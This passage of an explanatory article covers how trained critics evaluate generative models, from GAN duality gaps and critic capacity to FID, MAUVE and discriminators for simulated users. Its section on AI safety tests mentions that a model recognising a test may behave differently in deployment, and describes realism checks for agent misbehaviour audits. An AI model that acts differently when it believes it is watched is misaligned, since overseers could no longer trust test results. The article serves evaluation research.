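Both measures rank the GANs in the same order, although the top two are so close that their order could be due to chance. Within a single run, the gap's correlation with FID was 0.32 for the GAN with no normalisation or penalty and 0.87 to 0.94 for the others. The gap's first term alone had a correlation with FID of at least 0.85 for all four. Grnarova and colleagues suspect that in the unstable run the generator was sometimes improving while the discriminator got worse.

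A language-model developer can estimate the first term by training a new critic on saved outputs. Estimating the second term would require training a new generator, with another reinforcement-learning run for every checkpoint. The first term is therefore more practical for language models, and it also tracked FID more reliably.

### When the search gets stuck

A search that stops early finds only part of what a player could gain, so the estimated gap is usually too small. In one of Grnarova and colleagues' tests, the estimate for a collapsed GAN rose from 10.0 after 500 search steps to 12.3 after 2,000. The ranking of the five GANs in that test did not change, so estimates can still be useful if every system gets the same number of steps.

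*On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues, 2020) identifies a worse problem. The estimated gap can be close to zero even when at least one player could still do better elsewhere. This happens when training stops at a point where both players' gradients are zero, because copies that start from the same weights do not move.

The game f(x, y) = y² − x² shows how this happens. The first player again chooses x to minimise f and the second chooses y to maximise it, with both numbers between −1 and 1. At (0, 0), both slopes are zero, so a gradient search stays there and estimates a gap of 0. But by moving alone to either end of its range, the second player could raise f to 1 and the first could lower it to −1, so the true gap is 2.

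As a remedy, Sidheekh and colleagues propose adding a little random noise to each copy's weights before the search. In this example, if the noise moves y to 0.01 and the step size is 0.1, each step multiplies y by 1.2, and the search reaches the end of the range after 26 steps. At a true equilibrium, the search should instead return to where it started, so the gap stays near zero.

They tested this on simple clusters and four image datasets, using learning rates and update schedules that made some GANs converge and others fail. The original estimate often settled near zero even when a GAN had collapsed or diverged, while the new estimate stayed positive or oscillated above zero. The original estimate did detect several failures in Grnarova and colleagues' own experiments. It is most likely to settle near zero when a failed run has stopped changing.

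Enough noise raises the estimated gap even for a GAN that has converged. Sidheekh and colleagues found that the estimate separated successes from failures when the noise was about as large as the standard deviation of the network's weights. Even with noise, the search may settle at another poor stopping point and miss the best reply. A small estimated gap is therefore only weak evidence of success, although a large one is strong evidence of a problem.

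### What a limited critic cannot detect

A critic may also be too small to detect that a generator's outputs lack variety. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) proves that a generator can satisfy every critic of a given size while producing only a limited set of outputs. If critics have p parameters and ε is the largest tolerated difference between a critic's average scores on generated and reference data, roughly p/ε² outputs are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors, though the reference data may contain far more.

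The proof works much like an opinion poll. Suppose there are 1,000 possible critics, each of which scores outputs from 0 to 1, and a generator that only repeats 2,441 reference outputs chosen at random. For any one critic, the chance that the average score of this sample differs by more than 0.05 from the average for the whole reference distribution is about 1 in 100,000. The chance that this happens for at least one of the 1,000 critics is therefore at most 1%.

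With a billion possible critics, the generator would need only about 5,200 outputs, because the required number grows with the logarithm of the number of critics. The number of meaningfully different critics grows exponentially with the number of parameters, p, so the required number of outputs grows roughly in proportion to p. Showing the critic more reference data does not help, because its capacity sets the limit.

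A critic's limits are also useful for evaluation. Because it cannot fit every chance pattern in its training data, a large enough sample gives a result that also holds for new data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, warns that this guarantee covers only the chosen game, which may not capture everything about the data.

For a large language-model critic, the bound is too loose to predict a failure in practice. With 8 billion parameters and ε = 0.1, p/ε² is 800 billion outputs, far more than anyone would collect for an evaluation. The theorem does not imply that such a critic would accept a generator with only a few thousand outputs, or that ordinary training would produce such a generator. It does mean that success against critics of a known size can't establish that a generator covers the whole reference distribution.

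Simple checks can find problems that the critics miss. If a generator has only 2,441 equally likely outputs, a sample of 100 has an 87% chance of containing at least one repeat. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest checking for memorisation by comparing the outputs with both the generator's training data and reference data it never saw. If the outputs are harder to distinguish from the training data than from the unseen data, the generator has probably memorised some of its training data.

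### Measures with fixed features

A fixed-feature measure, such as FID, uses a network that never learns from the system under test. With a single feature, FID would be

(difference between the means)² + (difference between the standard deviations)²

Suppose a feature is always −1 or +1 in the reference data, equally often, while the generator draws it from a standard normal distribution. Both sets have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so FID is zero. A trained critic could separate them almost perfectly, because the generator hardly ever produces exactly −1 or +1.

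FID's features may also be unsuited to the data. Grnarova and colleagues tracked a GAN that generated maps of how matter is distributed in the universe, and compared FID and the duality gap with three measures that cosmologists use. FID's correlations with these measures ranged from 0.21 to 0.40, and the duality gap's ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. They attribute FID's weaker result to its features, which were designed for natural photographs.

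MAUVE is a similar measure for text. It converts pieces of text into lists of features, sorts them into clusters, and compares how often real and generated text falls into each. *DIAL* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2025) used it to evaluate simulated users of a mental-health chatbot. A true statement and an invented one with similar features may fall into the same cluster, in which case MAUVE will not detect the difference.

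Fixed features measure every system on the same scale, but each newly trained critic may respond to different properties. The two approaches work best together, because a new critic can detect differences that nobody thought to measure.

### Real and simulated users

Developers of conversational AI test their systems on language models that play the part of users. They now commonly train a new critic to judge how closely these simulated users resemble real ones.

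Some simulators are very easy to detect. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes each conversation with 19 numbers, including measures of how the user reacts to an assistant's mistakes. It then trains a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to tell human conversations from those of the default simulator in τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the simulated user, the classifier was 98.8% accurate on retail tasks not used in training. Developers can also check which features the classifier relied on most, which gives them something to fix.

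The same classifier then guided the search for more realistic simulated users, so its scores were no longer an independent measure of their realism. A fair evaluation would need a new critic trained on the new simulator's conversations.

A critic trained to detect one system may fail to detect another. Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026), in *ConvApparel*, collected 4,146 conversations between people and a shopping assistant, then used Google's Gemini models to build shopper simulators, one by prompting and another by fine-tuning on those conversations. A discriminator trained to detect the fine-tuned simulator recognised 98% of the prompted simulator's conversations as simulated, but one trained to detect the prompted simulator recognised only 4% of the fine-tuned simulator's.

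The fine-tuned simulator was still distinguishable from people. The study's main discriminator, which trained on conversations from several simulators, was about 99% accurate on human conversations it had not seen and gave every simulator a human-likeness score near zero. The prompted simulator probably had obvious cues that the fine-tuned one lacked, so a critic that had learned only those cues could not detect the fine-tuned one. RAL's outside evaluators also warrant caution, because they were not trained on its abstracts and might have caught more of them if they had been.

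Training one critic per system makes the test stricter but its results harder to compare across systems. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) therefore uses three detectors. One trains only on conversations from the simulator under test, another trains on conversations from all the simulators, and the third is Pangram-4, an existing detector of AI-written text. A conversation passes the combined test if at least one detector classifies it as real. This rule is lenient, since about 27% of simulated conversations would pass if each detector independently misclassified 10% of them.

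Zhu and colleagues train a new discriminator for each version of their simulator, using only that version's conversations, and then use the discriminator's scores to train the next version. They report that discriminator accuracy fell substantially over three rounds. This is better evidence of progress than a falling loss during joint training, because each discriminator judges a simulator that has not yet trained against it. With 400 test conversations, each accuracy has a standard error of up to 2.5 percentage points.

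### Style is easier to match than behaviour

Summary statistics can make a simulator look more realistic than it is. *AutoSim* (2026), which simulates users of conversational search, measures average message length, politeness and the share of short messages. It also trains a classifier to tell real messages from simulated ones. A developer can match the statistics by writing the target values into a prompt, but the classifier can still detect the simulated messages.

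*MIMESIS* (2026) found a similar disagreement. Frontier models scored higher than the paper's own simulator for similarity to human writing and interaction styles, but the paper's simulator was harder for a language-model judge to distinguish from people. Claude Opus 5, for example, scored 3.92 out of 5 for writing style, but the judge was about 92% accurate on its conversations, 42 points above chance. The judge's accuracy was 3.6 points closer to chance on the paper's simulator than on the strongest baseline, but the simulator was still easy to identify.

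A simulator that fools a critic may still respond unrealistically to a new situation. Meshi and colleagues tested for this by collecting human conversations with a helpful shopping assistant and a deliberately unhelpful one. People's frustration score rose from 0.06 to 0.16 with the unhelpful assistant, and their satisfaction fell from 0.38 to 0.23. A realistic simulator should show similar changes even if it has only seen conversations with the helpful assistant. The simulators built from human data adapted more realistically than the prompted simulator, although the discriminator could easily identify all of them.

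A simulated user is meant to predict how a system will perform with real people. Zhu and colleagues also tested this directly, and report a strong correlation between chatbots' failure rates with simulated users and with real ones. A simulator could pass such a test even if its writing style is recognisable, and could fail it despite sounding human if it never complains.

### How realistic are AI safety tests?

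Developers also compare tests of AI agents with real use, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in deployment. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) starts with 50 transcripts of people using Claude Code, a programming agent, for safety research. An automated auditor tries to re-create each interaction from the user's first message, and a language-model judge compares the result with the original. Both involve the same task, so the judge cannot use the topic as a cue.

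The judge sees each pair in both orders, which produces 100 judgements for each model tested, but these are not 100 independent results. If the judge always makes the same choice in both orders, the standard error of a 50% win rate is 7.1 points, not 5. The judge is also only prompted, with no training on the re-created transcripts. Meshi and colleagues found that untrained language models often did poorly at telling simulated conversations from real ones, so a high win rate against such a judge may overstate realism.

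*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) addresses another possible cue. It tests coding agents for misbehaviour, which could itself help a judge tell the tests from real use if all the real transcripts were harmless. The researchers therefore compared their tests with 20 harmless real sessions and 10 that contained misbehaviour. They also compared transcripts of similar length, so that the judge could not rely on length.

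### What should an evaluation disclose?

The result of a fresh-critic test means little unless developers also report the critic's size, its starting weights, how many examples it trained on and which parts of each output it saw. Reporting accuracy for several critic sizes and amounts of training data is even more useful. If accuracy is still rising at the largest setting, the true difference between the system and its reference is probably larger than the test suggests. Developers can also run the test on two sets of reference outputs, where accuracy should be close to 50%. Lopez-Paz and Oquab did this with research papers on a single topic, and their test wrongly found a difference in 0.2% of trials, within the 1% limit they had set.

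The report should explain how the developers split the data. If answers to the same prompt appear in both the training and test sets, the critic may recognise the prompt's content instead of learning a general difference. All answers to a prompt, and all conversations with one person, should therefore stay on the same side of the split. The developers should also state whether anyone ever trained the system against this critic or used its scores to choose a checkpoint.

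Developers should vary the critic's random seed as well as the generator's, and report the spread of the results. If they pick the most accurate of several critics, they need to pick it using separate validation data, as they would a checkpoint.

Reports of human tests need the same detail. *PersonaForge* (2026) reports that annotators could not reliably tell its simulated users from real ones, based on an accuracy of 51.6%. That figure matches 33 correct answers out of 64, which is consistent with a true accuracy from about 39% to 64%. If the annotators' true accuracy were 60%, about half of tests this size would fail to show that they did better than chance.

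The annotators' agreement was no better than chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of −0.04 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). The paper interprets this as a sign that the transcripts contained no clue the annotators could agree on, but careless or inexperienced annotators would produce the same result. Raw agreement can also be misleading, since two annotators who each call 70% of transcripts human at random will agree 58% of the time. Developers should therefore report the number of annotators and judgements along with the chance-corrected agreement, and include some obviously artificial transcripts to check that the annotators can detect a difference.
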